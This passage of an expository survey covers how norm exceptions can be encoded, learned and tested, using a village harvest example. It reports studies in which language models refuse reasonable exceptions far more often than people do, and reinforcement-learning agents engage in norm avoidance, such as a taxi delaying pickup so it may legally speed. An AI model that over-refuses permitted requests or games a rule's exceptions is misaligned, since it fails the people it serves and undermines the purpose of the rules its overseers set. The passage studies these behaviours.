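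Evidence can also conflict. Suppose the healer testifies that a farmer was ill in August, but a neighbour saw him mending his roof. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* argues that an AI system should first identify such an issue as unproven and then apply the rules on who bears the burden of proof. Under *Part IV Witnesses and Evidence* (2021) of the Magistrates' Courts Act, defendants in magistrates' courts in England and Wales must prove any exemption they rely on. A village with this rule would find the farmer in violation because his illness is unproven.

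In *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, Calegari and Sartor (2020) turn this approach into a two-stage program. The program first labels each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, ignoring the burden of proof. It then uses the burden to resolve undecided arguments. When someone has to prove a claim, an argument for that claim fails unless it defeats every opposing argument and each of its steps is accepted.

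In one example, a woman has shot a robber dead, and it is uncertain whether he was threatening her with a gun. The prosecution must disprove self-defence and cannot, so the program rejects the murder charge. In another, a doctor must prove that she was not negligent, but it is uncertain whether she followed the medical guidelines, so the program finds her liable.

The program can find the doctor liable and still leave the question about the guidelines undecided. A village monitor should likewise store "illness unproven" beside the farmer's violation, so that if a witness turns up later, the villagers will know which verdict to reopen.

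The village can also postpone deciding whether an idle farmer was exempt, because the answer doesn't matter until the farmer asks for food in January. This gives the monitor months to search for records and ask for evidence. If doubt remains, the village should compare the two possible mistakes. Feeding a healthy idler uses up one unit of food, while refusing a sick farmer may lead to the farmer's death. That favours presuming exemption as long as there is food to spare, but a village that announces this policy in spring should expect more farmers to idle.

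### Four kinds of disobedience

Once a monitor establishes that an agent broke a norm, the village still has to decide how to respond. Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as intentional violation and divide it into four types.

| Type | Reason the agent gives | Publicity | Attitude to the penalty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | No justification | Hides the act | Wants to avoid it | Penalty, and a check on the monitoring |
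| Justified exception | A justification | Does not mind either way | Expects a waiver | Record the breach and waive the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | A case for changing the norm | Wants attention | Accepts it | Penalty, and a review of the norm |
| Trolling | None | Wants attention | Wants it | Penalty, but no influence on reform |

A driverless taxi that speeds to save time commits a direct violation. If it speeds because a passenger needs urgent medical help, it has a justification. Activists who post banned images of breasts on a platform because they think the ban hampers cancer screening and breastfeeding are engaging in civil disobedience. A car is a troll if it always speeds because its owner wants to show everyone that he can afford the fines.

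In this scheme, a "justified exception" justifies a breach of the norm rather than exempting the agent from it. The taxi breaks the speed limit and the institution then waives the fine, whereas an ambulance in T-NORM never owes the charge. Slavkovik and colleagues keep these waivers in an enforcement policy, separate from the norms, so that the breach stays on record.

Their system handles each event in three stages:

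1. **Monitoring.** The program uses facts such as the agent's role, the place and any emergency to determine which norms apply, then checks whether the agent broke one. Exemptions take effect here. A sick villager has broken nothing, so the case ends.
2. **Assessment.** The program considers the agent's reasons and assigns the breach to exactly one type.
3. **Response.** The institution applies the measures for that type.

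Assessment requires information that a sensor cannot supply. Before accepting a justification, the program must check that it is relevant to the breach, fits the account of what happened and does not contradict reliable evidence. An excuse must pass the same check, and it makes the violation unintentional, which usually means a milder response. The farmer whom the constable misinformed about the sick list has an excuse of this kind.

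Civil disobedience requires a public declaration, a valid explanation, a stated protest against the norm and a willingness to accept the penalty. Having a witness is not enough, since people also see violations that agents meant to hide. For trolling, the program needs confirmation that the agent offers no reason, along with signs such as boasting and evidence that the agent wants the penalty.

If information is missing or inconsistent, the program tries to complete the record before it assigns a type. It distinguishes an agent who has declined to give a reason from one whose reason is still unknown. If the inquiry shows that an idle farmer was ill, the program repeats the monitoring stage and finds no breach. The program also records any later change of type, so nobody can alter a case secretly.

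Anything that fits no other type counts as a direct violation, including a claim that fails the checks. The presumption is therefore against the agent, but it is mild for those who make a claim, because a claim can pass without a certificate if nothing reliable contradicts it. A sick villager who says nothing and has no record of the illness is classed with the grasshopper. So is a farmer who openly stops work to protest the bard's exemption but refuses to accept the penalty, and the village then loses a complaint that might have improved the norm.

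Slavkovik and colleagues also model how an agent decides whether to disobey. In their example, an activist compares posting a banned image in open protest with obeying the ban. Posting is acceptable because the reasons for it have a total weight of 8 and the reasons against it have a total weight of 3. Obeying is unacceptable because the reasons against it weigh 5 and the reasons for it weigh 4, so the activist posts the image. The weights are invented, but they account for the expected penalty, so an institution that changes its penalties can also change which type of disobedience occurs.

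This work is conceptual analysis. Slavkovik and colleagues considered testing a small system but judged that it would reveal no more about their design's weaknesses than analysis could. Without an experiment, there is no evidence of how often the program would mistake a troll for a protester, and a troll who learned to recite a protest and accept the fine might well pass for one. Slavkovik and colleagues also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave appeals to future work. A real village would need appeals from the start, because a mistake about a farmer's motives could leave the farmer without food.

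## Comparing encoded exceptions with people's judgments

A monitor can apply every exemption on time and still exempt the wrong people. To check whether it does, the modeller has to ask villagers to judge particular cases and compare their answers with the program's. Assuming that villagers are rational and self-interested isn't enough. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite economic experiments in fifteen societies, none of which behaved as standard game theory predicts.

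### Jumping the queue

The norm against cutting in line suits this kind of study because nearly everyone knows it and accepts some exceptions to it. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) wrote 25 scenarios in which someone wants to go straight to the front, with twelve set at a deli, seven at a bathroom and six at airport security. For example, one customer has dropped a soup spoon, another is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and a passenger's flight leaves in 20 minutes. Of the 407 people who took part online, 301 passed an attention check. Each participant judged the scenarios for one place, answering yes or no when asked if cutting was acceptable.

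Participants also rated, from −50 to +50, how much worse or better off the cutting would make the person who cut, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line combined. They were also asked how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in line, which Awad and colleagues call universalization. Half the participants gave their ratings before their judgments and half afterwards, but the order had no detectable effect in any scenario.

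The answers rule out two simple encodings. If people had applied a flat ban, almost everyone would have said no every time. If they had applied a ban with one exception, for people who don't want the main service (such as the customer who only needs a spoon), nearly everyone would have agreed on each scenario. Instead, the share of yeses varied gradually across scenarios.

Universalization had the strongest correlation with the judgments. The worse participants thought things would go if everyone cut in line, the less likely they were to accept it. The benefit to the person cutting had no detectable influence, which is surprising if exemptions are supposed to depend on need. One possible reason is that some participants thought cutting in line did little for the person doing it.

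A modeller could ask the same question about N1, namely what would happen if every villager in this condition stayed at home. The harvest would hardly change if the condition were two burnt hands, but the village would starve if it were tiredness. To answer, people have to consider the whole harvest while they judge a single case.

### From ratings to a formal model

To represent these judgments, Awad and colleagues extend conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net is a graph of preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white if there is meat. Their version, the SEP-net, has three types of variable:

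- **Scenario variables** record the facts, such as the place and the reason for cutting. Nobody has preferences among them.
- **Evaluation variables** hold estimates, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be. A function computes each estimate from the scenario and sometimes from other estimates.
- **Preference variables** hold the verdict. A table gives the preferred answer for each combination of the values that the verdict depends on.

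A program fixes the scenario, computes the estimates and looks up the verdict. An arrow can also lead directly from a scenario variable to the verdict, to represent someone who applies a rule without considering the consequences.

Awad and colleagues used significance tests to decide which arrows to draw in their network. Participants judged the airport differently from the deli and the bathroom, so the network has a direct arrow from the place to the verdict, but none from the benefit to the person cutting in line. These tests show which variables matter, but not how accurately the network would predict judgments of a twenty-sixth scenario.

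For N1, the scenario variables might be a villager's condition and how long it lasts, and the evaluation variables might be the food lost and the pain that work would cause. The evaluation variables resemble the value labels in an AATS+V, except that they come from villagers' ratings, not the modeller's assumptions. However, the table allows only one preferred answer for each combination. If villagers split 60 to 40, the modeller needs a separate network for each villager or a probabilistic version.

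### Measuring agreement

The share of cases in which the encoding and the villagers give the same answer can be a very misleading measure when exemptions are rare. Suppose the villagers judge 100 people and consider five exempt. Encoding A has no exceptions, so it agrees with the villagers in 95 cases but misses all five exemptions. Encoding B recognises four of the five but also exempts six people who the villagers think should work, so it agrees in only 93 cases.

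| | Encoding A | Encoding B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 100 people | 95% | 93% |
| Agreement on the 5 exempt people | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement on the other 95 | 100% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.5 |

Encoding A matches 95% of the judgments but gets all five exempt cases wrong. If those five people can't work, N2 leaves them all without food. Encoding B leaves one person without food. Its six extra exemptions reduce the harvest from 190 units to 178, which is still plenty for 100 people.

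Cohen's kappa exposes the problem by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The villagers exempt 5% of people and encoding B exempts 10%, so by chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 86% of cases. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, or (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.5. Reporting agreement separately for exempt and non-exempt people is even simpler.

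*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses 148 short cases about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. People thought it acceptable to break the rule in 58 of the cases. A program that always judges breaking the rule unacceptable is therefore right in 61% of cases, even though it misses every permitted exception.

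A random sample of villagers will also contain few exempt people. If there are only five, one mistake changes the score for exempt cases by 20 percentage points. The modeller should therefore write extra cases, including some that differ in only one fact, such as a farmer who is ill for two weeks, six weeks or all summer. People allowed the exception in half of the queue cases that Jin and colleagues used.

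People can also disagree with each other. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, asked 210 people what a speaker meant by deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "hand me the spatula" in a kitchen with clean and dirty spatulas. They kept the 51 scenes in which more people chose the object a norm pointed to than any other. Even in those scenes, agreement between people, measured by kappa (0 is chance level), ranged from −0.11 to 0.22 depending on the norm. Agreement was much higher in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, where two outside evaluators answered questions about plain stories of knocking on doors and keeping one's place in line. Their kappas with the researchers were 0.93 and 0.90.

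If 60% of villagers would exempt a farmer with hay fever and 40% would not, any yes-or-no encoding will contradict at least 40% of them. It makes sense to score the encoding on cases where villagers largely agree and to send the other cases to the village council.

The wording of the question matters too. Participants who say that cutting in line is acceptable may think that the norm did not apply, or that the person had a good reason to break it. N2 treats these cases differently in the village, so the modeller should ask participants both whether this farmer broke the rule and whether the others should feed the farmer.

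### Language models and exceptions

Language models offer another way to handle exceptions, since they can judge a case without anyone encoding it first. The early results were poor. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was right in 64% of the cases that Jin and colleagues collected, barely more than the program that always answers no. About 99% of its errors came from applying the rule when people would have allowed an exception.

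Jin and colleagues then had the model answer questions about the purpose of the rule, whether the act would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Accuracy rose only to 66%, but the errors were more balanced, with 67% now due to sticking to the rule. The model had the most trouble with purposes, doing worse than random guessing. For example, the camp banned cannonballing to protect children's art from splashes or to keep the noise from distracting the children, but the model sometimes upheld the ban on a day with no art class.

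DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 models ten scenarios, each with six degrees of deviation from a policy. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and to spend no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. At $10.01, 92% of people bought it. When the policy was to take back shirts only in their original condition, 73% accepted one that had arrived torn. People became stricter as the deviation grew. Most would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 91% refused at 15 miles.

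The models refused almost regardless of the degree. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree, and Google's models, the most flexible, did so in 48. Asking a model to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. GPT-4o refused to pay the extra cent for the flour under both consequentialism, because the friend might be upset, and virtue ethics, because the purchase would show a lack of integrity.

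Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples, worked better. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the refusal rates of models and people.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

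GPT-4o learned much more from 50 explanations per scenario than from 303 bare answers, while Gemini did slightly better with bare answers. DiSorbo and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o on only four or five of the scenarios because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets. A model could also have narrowed the gap with people's judgments simply by refusing less often. To rule this out, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the degrees of deviation. The models matched people better when the degrees were in the right order, so they had learned something about when to be lenient.

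These models date from 2024 and 2025, but a more recent test found similar behaviour. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that did not deserve compliance because they were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75% of the time. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule might not hold, but they usually refused anyway. The 75% covers all these types of rule, so the rate for justified exceptions alone could be higher or lower. Helping someone evade a rule is also a different task from deciding whether the rule applies to them.

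A test without exceptions can make a model look more capable than it is. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, the two best models typically answered over 96% of questions about written stories correctly. But the people in those stories follow or break familiar norms, and none of them is exempt from them.

### Learning a community's norms by taking part

People often learn who is exempt by watching who breaks a rule without being punished. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn norms from this type of evidence. The model controls a newcomer in a small simulated café, where the other agents know a norm that nobody states. Li and colleagues made up 50 arbitrary norms so that models could not already know them. One requires everyone to leave by the left door, and another allows movement only on even-numbered turns. When an agent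 breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for everyone to see.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its best guess as it goes. It then goes through six test episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a library or a bank. It succeeds only if it completes its task without a violation.

| Who was tested | Success in the café | Success in an unfamiliar place |
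|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People (best result for each of 25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when given the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm. The human figures show that people can solve the tasks, but a typical person would do worse than those figures suggest.

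The models' guesses improved most after they violated the norm themselves, less after another agent violated it, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but it revised its guess only after it was penalised for a move of its own. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success with unfamiliar norms from 0% to at most 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

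None of the 50 norms exempts anyone, so Li and colleagues did not test exceptions directly. But their result suggests exemptions would be hard for these models to learn. A newcomer to the village learns that N1 exists by playing in summer and going hungry in winter. To learn that the child is exempt, the newcomer has to notice that the child plays and still gets food. The models made the least use of this kind of evidence, which comes from other people's unpunished conduct.

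The village is also harder than the café because a missing punishment can have several explanations. In NormGym, a red X follows every violation, so unmarked conduct is always permitted. In the village, an idle man who gets food in January may be exempt, or a kind neighbour may have fed him anyway.

### Learning exceptions from records

The modeller could instead run a data-mining program on the village's records of who worked and who got food. Such programs find common patterns easily, so they should find N1. Exceptions are harder to find because each one covers few people. A village of ten produces 200 records in twenty summers. The constable's exemption accounts for 20 of them, but the farmer with burnt hands may appear only once. Many programs discard patterns that occur in only a few records, since these are often errors. If the program keeps every such pattern, it will also turn overlooked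 violations into exemptions.

The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* presents ARIA, a method for extracting exceptions from data. ARIA looks for reasons that make a norm inapplicable in a context, and for further reasons that make it apply again. Each possible value of an attribute becomes an argument, and numerical attributes such as age can be divided into six ranges. The result is a graph of arguments that attack each other, much like the frameworks in which *Sick* attacks N1's attack on *Play*. A modeller can therefore read the exceptions ARIA proposes and reject any that make no sense.

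The thesis compares the accuracy of ARIA and a support vector machine, a standard classification program whose decisions are harder to interpret, on several datasets. Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a method finds rare exceptions, because a method can miss them and still score high, as encoding A did with 95%. A better test would be to build artificial records with known exemptions, some covering one villager in ten and others only one in a hundred, and count how many the method recovers.

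Until a method passes such a test, it is safer to use records to draft the common exemptions and to ask villagers about the rare ones. A villager can say whether burnt hands excuse someone from the harvest even if the case has never come up.

### Does the majority decide who ought to be exempt?

Awad and colleagues say they study what people think is right, not what is right. The two are closer for social norms than elsewhere, because a village's norms depend partly on what the villagers accept. If nearly all villagers treat carers as exempt from N1, an encoding that obliges carers to work misdescribes the village's norms.

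That still doesn't show that the exemptions are fair. In the village of ten, the seven farmers outnumber the child, the sick adult and the constable. If the farmers voted to end all three exemptions, an encoding without exceptions would match the majority's judgment, even though three people would starve. Villagers behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would reject that rule, since any of them might turn out to be the child.

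When villagers judge exemptions one at a time, majorities can also approve more than the harvest can support, because the villagers do not see the total. A survey should therefore tell them how many others are exempt and what the village would lose by granting another exemption.

Sometimes the people surveyed have no authority over the rule. In the study by DiSorbo and colleagues, 79% of participants would have given food stamps immediately to a family whose income was one dollar over the limit. That result is a good reason to ask lawmakers to reconsider the limit, but it does not give a welfare officer the power to ignore it. The participants all lived in the United States, and DiSorbo and colleagues expect that a model trained on their answers would fit people in other regions less well. They add that professionals may follow rules more closely than laypeople.

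The modeller should therefore record the villagers' judgments separately from the exemptions the village has adopted. If most villagers would feed a farmer whom the encoding treats as a violator, the encoding may contain a mistake that a programmer can correct, or it may correctly apply a norm that the village no longer supports and that only the village can change.

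## Testing exemptions with learning agents and simulated populations

An encoding can match every judgment the villagers gave and still fail when agents act on it. The survey may have missed a combination of circumstances, such as a farmer who falls ill while responsible for feeding a child. Villagers who know the exemptions may also change their behaviour to qualify. A solver can find the missed combinations before any agent acts, but the modeller has to let agents learn, or simulate a whole population, to see how behaviour changes.

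### Four checks on the encoding

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool for checking rules that govern assistive robots and similar machines. One such rule requires a robot to open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. The tool translates the rules into logic, and a solver then searches for situations that reveal a fault. In one case, a robot must call the emergency services when a smoke alarm sounds, but a separate rule forbids it from calling for a person on the floor who has not consented. If both situations arise at once, the robot cannot obey both rules. Eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, wrote 233 rules for an earlier version of the tool, and the checks found 40 faults.

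The village needs four checks of this type. The first is whether every exempt villager can survive. The modeller uses the solver to search for a run in which everyone obeys the norms and an exempt villager starves. The original N1 and N2 fail this check because the child starves under them. Assigning one farmer to feed the child leaves a less obvious failure. If that farmer falls ill in July and harvests nothing, the child starves although nobody has broken a norm, so the village needs a rule that passes the duty to someone else.

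No villager should be bound by N1 and exempt from it at the same time. Suppose the village raises the age of exemption from twelve to fourteen but forgets to change an older rule that everyone aged twelve or over must help with the harvest. A thirteen-year-old girl is then both allowed to stay away and required to help. Testing only a six-year-old and a thirty-year-old would not reveal this conflict.

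Every exception should also be able to occur. If a farmer who falls ill in summer needs a certificate to be exempt, but the healer signs certificates only in spring, no farmer will get this exemption in any run of the model. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) proves that a solver can detect similar faults, such as redundant rules. A rule is redundant exactly when no behaviour breaks it while obeying all the others.

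Finally, the norm should still bind everyone who has no good reason for an exemption. To test this, the modeller searches for a run in which a healthy adult with no office is idle all summer without violating any norm. Such a run is possible if carers are exempt and caring for an adult counts, because two healthy farmers can register as each other's carers. All seven farmers could register in a circle, each as the next one's carer, and nobody would harvest anything.

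*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) advises resolving conflicts before running the other checks, because situations in which the rules conflict drop out of those checks. If the village banned children from the fields instead of exempting them, a girl of thirteen could not obey both rules. The solver would then find no run in which everyone obeys, so it would not report that she might starve.

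### Agents that learn from rewards

These checks show what the rules allow, but not what agents will choose. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions pay. A common method keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it updates the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

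Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The learning rate α sets how fast the estimates change, and γ sets how much future rewards count.

Designers usually teach such an agent a norm by punishing violations with negative rewards, so they have to decide which actions to punish. If they punish every idle summer, the agent will learn to work even when it is sick.

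Neufeld uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, the rule system with priorities and defeaters, to make this decision. At each step, a program turns the current state into facts, adds the norms and checks whether they forbid the agent's action. The agent is punished only if the action is forbidden, so a permitted right turn at a red light, for example, goes unpunished. The agent can thus learn the exception without anyone listing the states where it applies.

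Neufeld tested the method on a version of Pac-Man in which the player is forbidden to eat ghosts, even though eating them scores points. The agent kept separate estimates for points and violations. Neufeld tried using a weighted sum of the two, and then tried giving priority to avoiding violations. Both approaches produced the same behaviour, and the size of the punishment made no difference.

An agent can learn an exception this way only if it encounters the exception during training. If illness strikes one summer in a hundred, the agent gets very little practice at acting while ill. The modeller should therefore start some training runs with a sick villager and test those cases separately.

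A later method, the normative restraining bolt, attaches a punishment to a formula describing a norm violation. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give permissions their own formulas, called exception specifications. For N1, the violation formula would be "at some point it is summer and the villager is not working", and the exception formula would add "and the villager is sick". The designers punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, because an agent rewarded for complying may prolong its task to collect more rewards.

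Restraining bolts require designers to find suitable punishments by trial and error and to retrain the agent whenever a norm changes, according to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025). A village that exempted carers in June would have to retrain its agents. The paper that AIhub describes addresses these problems by treating each norm as a separate objective and ranking the objectives.

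Neufeld and colleagues point out that a strict ranking can also go wrong. If every course of action carries some risk of breaking the highest norm, the agent may ignore everything else to reduce that risk slightly. For example, a farmer whose highest norm is never to injure anyone might stay indoors all summer. They propose a looser ranking, in which a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one.

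### A taxi that may stop in the road

Neufeld's method takes the norms and their priorities as given. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz has stakeholders argue about whether a norm holds in the current situation. Each stakeholder supplies a stored set of arguments and attacks, called an avatar, so the agent can learn without consulting anyone.

One norm forbids stopping in the road. The taxi company's avatar attacks this norm by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi, but withdraws the exception if the taxi is off duty. The police avatar attacks the exception if there is parking nearby or the road is high-speed.

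A component called the judge combines the arguments that apply and computes the grounded extension. If the norm is in the extension and the taxi has not complied, the judge reports a violation. If the arguments leave the norm undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. If the tie remains, the norm does not count. A modeller who used this design for N1 should check for unresolved disputes, because each one would release a villager from work.

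Suppose a taxi in service sees a customer at the roadside in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h. There is a car park nearby, so the exception for taxis fails. After training, the agent's estimates might be:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

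The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest reward, so it drives to the car park at 50 km/h. Alcaraz calls this method LEX. He prefers it to subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty.

A variant called DLEX tolerates a small number of expected violations. If one action has an expected reward of 10 with no violations and another has an expected reward of 15 with 0.2 expected violations, LEX selects the first, while DLEX with a tolerance of 0.3 selects the second.

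Alcaraz trained both versions for two million steps in simulated streets on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi collects a passenger, in the road or at a parking spot, and drives to a building. It may not drive on the pavement, speed or stop in the road. The ban on stopping has the exception described above. The taxi may also speed if it is running late, which in the model means having a passenger in the evening.

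| Environment | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | The basic version | 77 points out of a possible 79 without violations |
| Taxi-B | Time costs nothing until the taxi has a passenger | The maximum of 140.5 points without violations |
| Taxi-C | The speed limit sometimes applies even when the taxi is late | The taxi obeys the limit when it is reimposed |
| Taxi-D | The pavement offers a useful shortcut | LEX avoids the shortcut; DLEX takes it, with one violation and a higher reward |

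The two missing points in Taxi-A are due to the timing of an exemption. The taxi is off duty in the morning, and it could not tell from its inputs exactly when morning would end, so it took a step back instead of collecting its passenger. If an exemption applies only from a certain moment, the agent needs to know when that moment comes.

The DLEX result in Taxi-D shows why a modeller should not use tolerance as a substitute for exemptions. With a tolerance of one violation, each of the seven farmers could take a summer off, and if they all chose the same summer, the village would starve.

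In Taxi-B, the taxi violated no norms and earned the maximum, but it did so by waiting until evening to collect its passenger so that it would be allowed to speed.

### Norm avoidance

The waiting taxi is an example of norm avoidance, which means creating the conditions for an exception to escape a norm. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes it as following a norm's formal rules while getting round its purpose. In another example, Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if the ghost is next to him. Eating ghosts earns points, so he has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts. Some people also avoided a norm this way during the Covid-19 lockdowns, adopting dogs because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

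Alcaraz's thesis defines norm avoidance for learning agents. An agent avoids a norm if it acts contrary to the norm while an exception applies, unless it has one of two excuses:

- Something other than the agent caused the exception to apply, and the agent had no way to reach its goal while complying.
- The agent caused the exception to apply while pursuing a goal by a route that complied with the norm, and no other compliant route would have left the norm in force.

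(The wording in the thesis requires both, but its test cases accept either.) An agent is responsible for the exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely to apply.

To test possible remedies, Alcaraz varied three conditions: whether the agent caused the exception, whether it could reach its goal while complying, and whether a second goal gave it an independent reason to cause the exception. Two of the eight combinations made no sense, because an agent cannot cause an exception that already applies. Alcaraz turned the other six into small test cases.

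Alcaraz compared an agent that only maximises reward with three remedies. All three put avoiding violations first:

- **Lex** next avoids acting contrary to norms whose exceptions the agent itself caused, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two steps before reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and complying even with norms that something else has switched off.
- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C, but excuses an agent that caused an exception while pursuing a goal by a compliant route.

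| Case | Intended behaviour | Methods that fail |
|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked, and there is no detour | Use the pavement | None |
| The same, but there is a detour | Take the detour | Reward only, Lex |
| A home energy system may buy extra power only if it has used less than it needs, so it uses less on purpose | Use the normal amount and buy nothing | Reward only |
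| The same, but it uses less because it shares power with neighbours | Share power and buy more | Reward only, Lex, Lex-C |
| A tram may speed if it is late, so it waits for more passengers | Leave on time | Reward only |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is a goal in itself | Wait, then obey the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Reward only |

The reward-only agent behaved as intended in one case, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Lex failed the detour case because the car did not cause the obstacle. In the fourth case, Lex and Lex-C were too strict because they shared power but did not buy any, although the system had a good reason for using less. Alcaraz accepts that some designers may prefer this strictness and suggests that they use Lex-C.

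The remedies worked as designed in six small, predictable examples, but these results do not show how well they would work in a large environment where outcomes are uncertain. Alcaraz did not apply them to the taxi grid. The remedies also do not cover agents who help each other qualify for exceptions, as the farmers did by registering as each other's carers.

### Telling avoidance from legitimate use

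The definition gives a reasonable result for the taxi in Taxi-B. If the taxi had delivered its passenger before evening, the speed limit would have stayed in force, so the taxi is responsible for the exception. It also had a compliant way to reach its goal, so neither excuse applies.

Whether the village constable is excused depends on which goals the modeller lists. The constable causes an exception to N1 by accepting the office. If the constable's goals include keeping order, the second excuse applies, because nobody can patrol all summer without leaving the fields. If they include only food and pleasure, the constable counts as avoiding the norm.

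The definition can also be too harsh on accidents. Suppose a farmer breaks her leg dancing at the spring fair and cannot work that summer. Staying at home would have made the injury less likely, so by this test she is responsible for her exemption, even though she did not dance in order to miss the harvest.

A villager who is injured while dancing, and so excused from work, can hide whether she danced to get the exemption. With learning agents, the modeller can test for such motives by training them once with the exception and once without it. If a taxi stops waiting for evening when the speeding exception is removed, the exception was its reason for waiting. If farmers dance just as often without the exemption for injuries, they were not dancing to avoid work.

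It is often better to change an exception than to forbid what agents do to qualify for it. A ban on adopting dogs during a lockdown would have kept some people from avoiding the rules, but also stopped people who simply wanted a dog. The village could change its exception by appointing carers itself instead of letting farmers register each other, and a tram company could let trams speed only when the delay was outside their control.

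### A robot that needs a permit

Agents can also use an exception in planning without learning it from rewards. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a 3-by-3 grid. The centre cell was off-limits, but a green sign permitted entry, and the permission took priority over the ban. To turn the sign green, the robot had to take the cube to a yellow cell without crossing the centre.

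The robot used a learned model to predict where each push would take the cube. Waldner and colleagues compared three ways of treating the law. An obedient robot discarded any push it predicted would be illegal, a second robot weighed violations against progress, and a third ignored the law. The table shows how often each moved the cube into the centre when it had the chance.

| Robot | Centre forbidden | Centre permitted |
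|---|---|---|
| Obeys the law | 7.4% | 53.5% |
| Weighs violations as a cost | 20.4% | 45.0% |
| Ignores the law | 72.7% | 35.6% |

The obedient robot entered the centre about seven times as often when it had permission, while the robot that ignored the law showed no such increase. This suggests the obedient robot was using the exception. A permission leaves the robot free to go round the centre, so the 53.5% is not a compliance rate.

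Mistakes about the facts caused many failures. The obedient robot kept the whole cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of its 400 runs, compared with 93% for a version that knew the cube's exact position. Adding a safety margin around the cube raised the obedient robot's figure to 88.7%. Another rule required the robot to leave the centre if it was there illegally. This rule applied 129 times, but in 68 of those the cube was not in the centre. A similar error in the village would be to order a sick farmer back to work because a monitor mistook her for someone else.

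The verdict also depended on how Waldner and colleagues measured whether the cube was "in the centre cell". The obedient robot complied with the ban in 94.8% of runs when they judged by the middle of the cube along its whole path, but in 65.5% of the same runs when they judged by the cube's entire area.

In a second experiment, they withdrew the permission partway through. In 112 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre with permission when the sign changed, so the robot was suddenly in breach. In 40 other runs, the cube was in the centre without permission. Under the duty to leave, the robot moved the cube out by the next step in 114 of these 152 runs. A village that ends an exemption in July will put people in the same position, but they cannot make up for lost farm work in one step. It would be fairer to let existing exemptions run until the end of summer.

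### Virginia in the spring of 2020

Studying how an exemption affects a whole society requires simulating many agents, not a single taxi or robot. In *A framework for modeling human behavior in large-scale agent-based epidemic simulations*, de Mooij, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023) simulated the spread of Covid-19 in Virginia with agents who individually decide whether to obey the rules. They built a synthetic population of about 7.7 million people with realistic ages, households, jobs and weekly schedules. They ran the full population to test the software's speed and used 119,087 agents from four counties to study policy.

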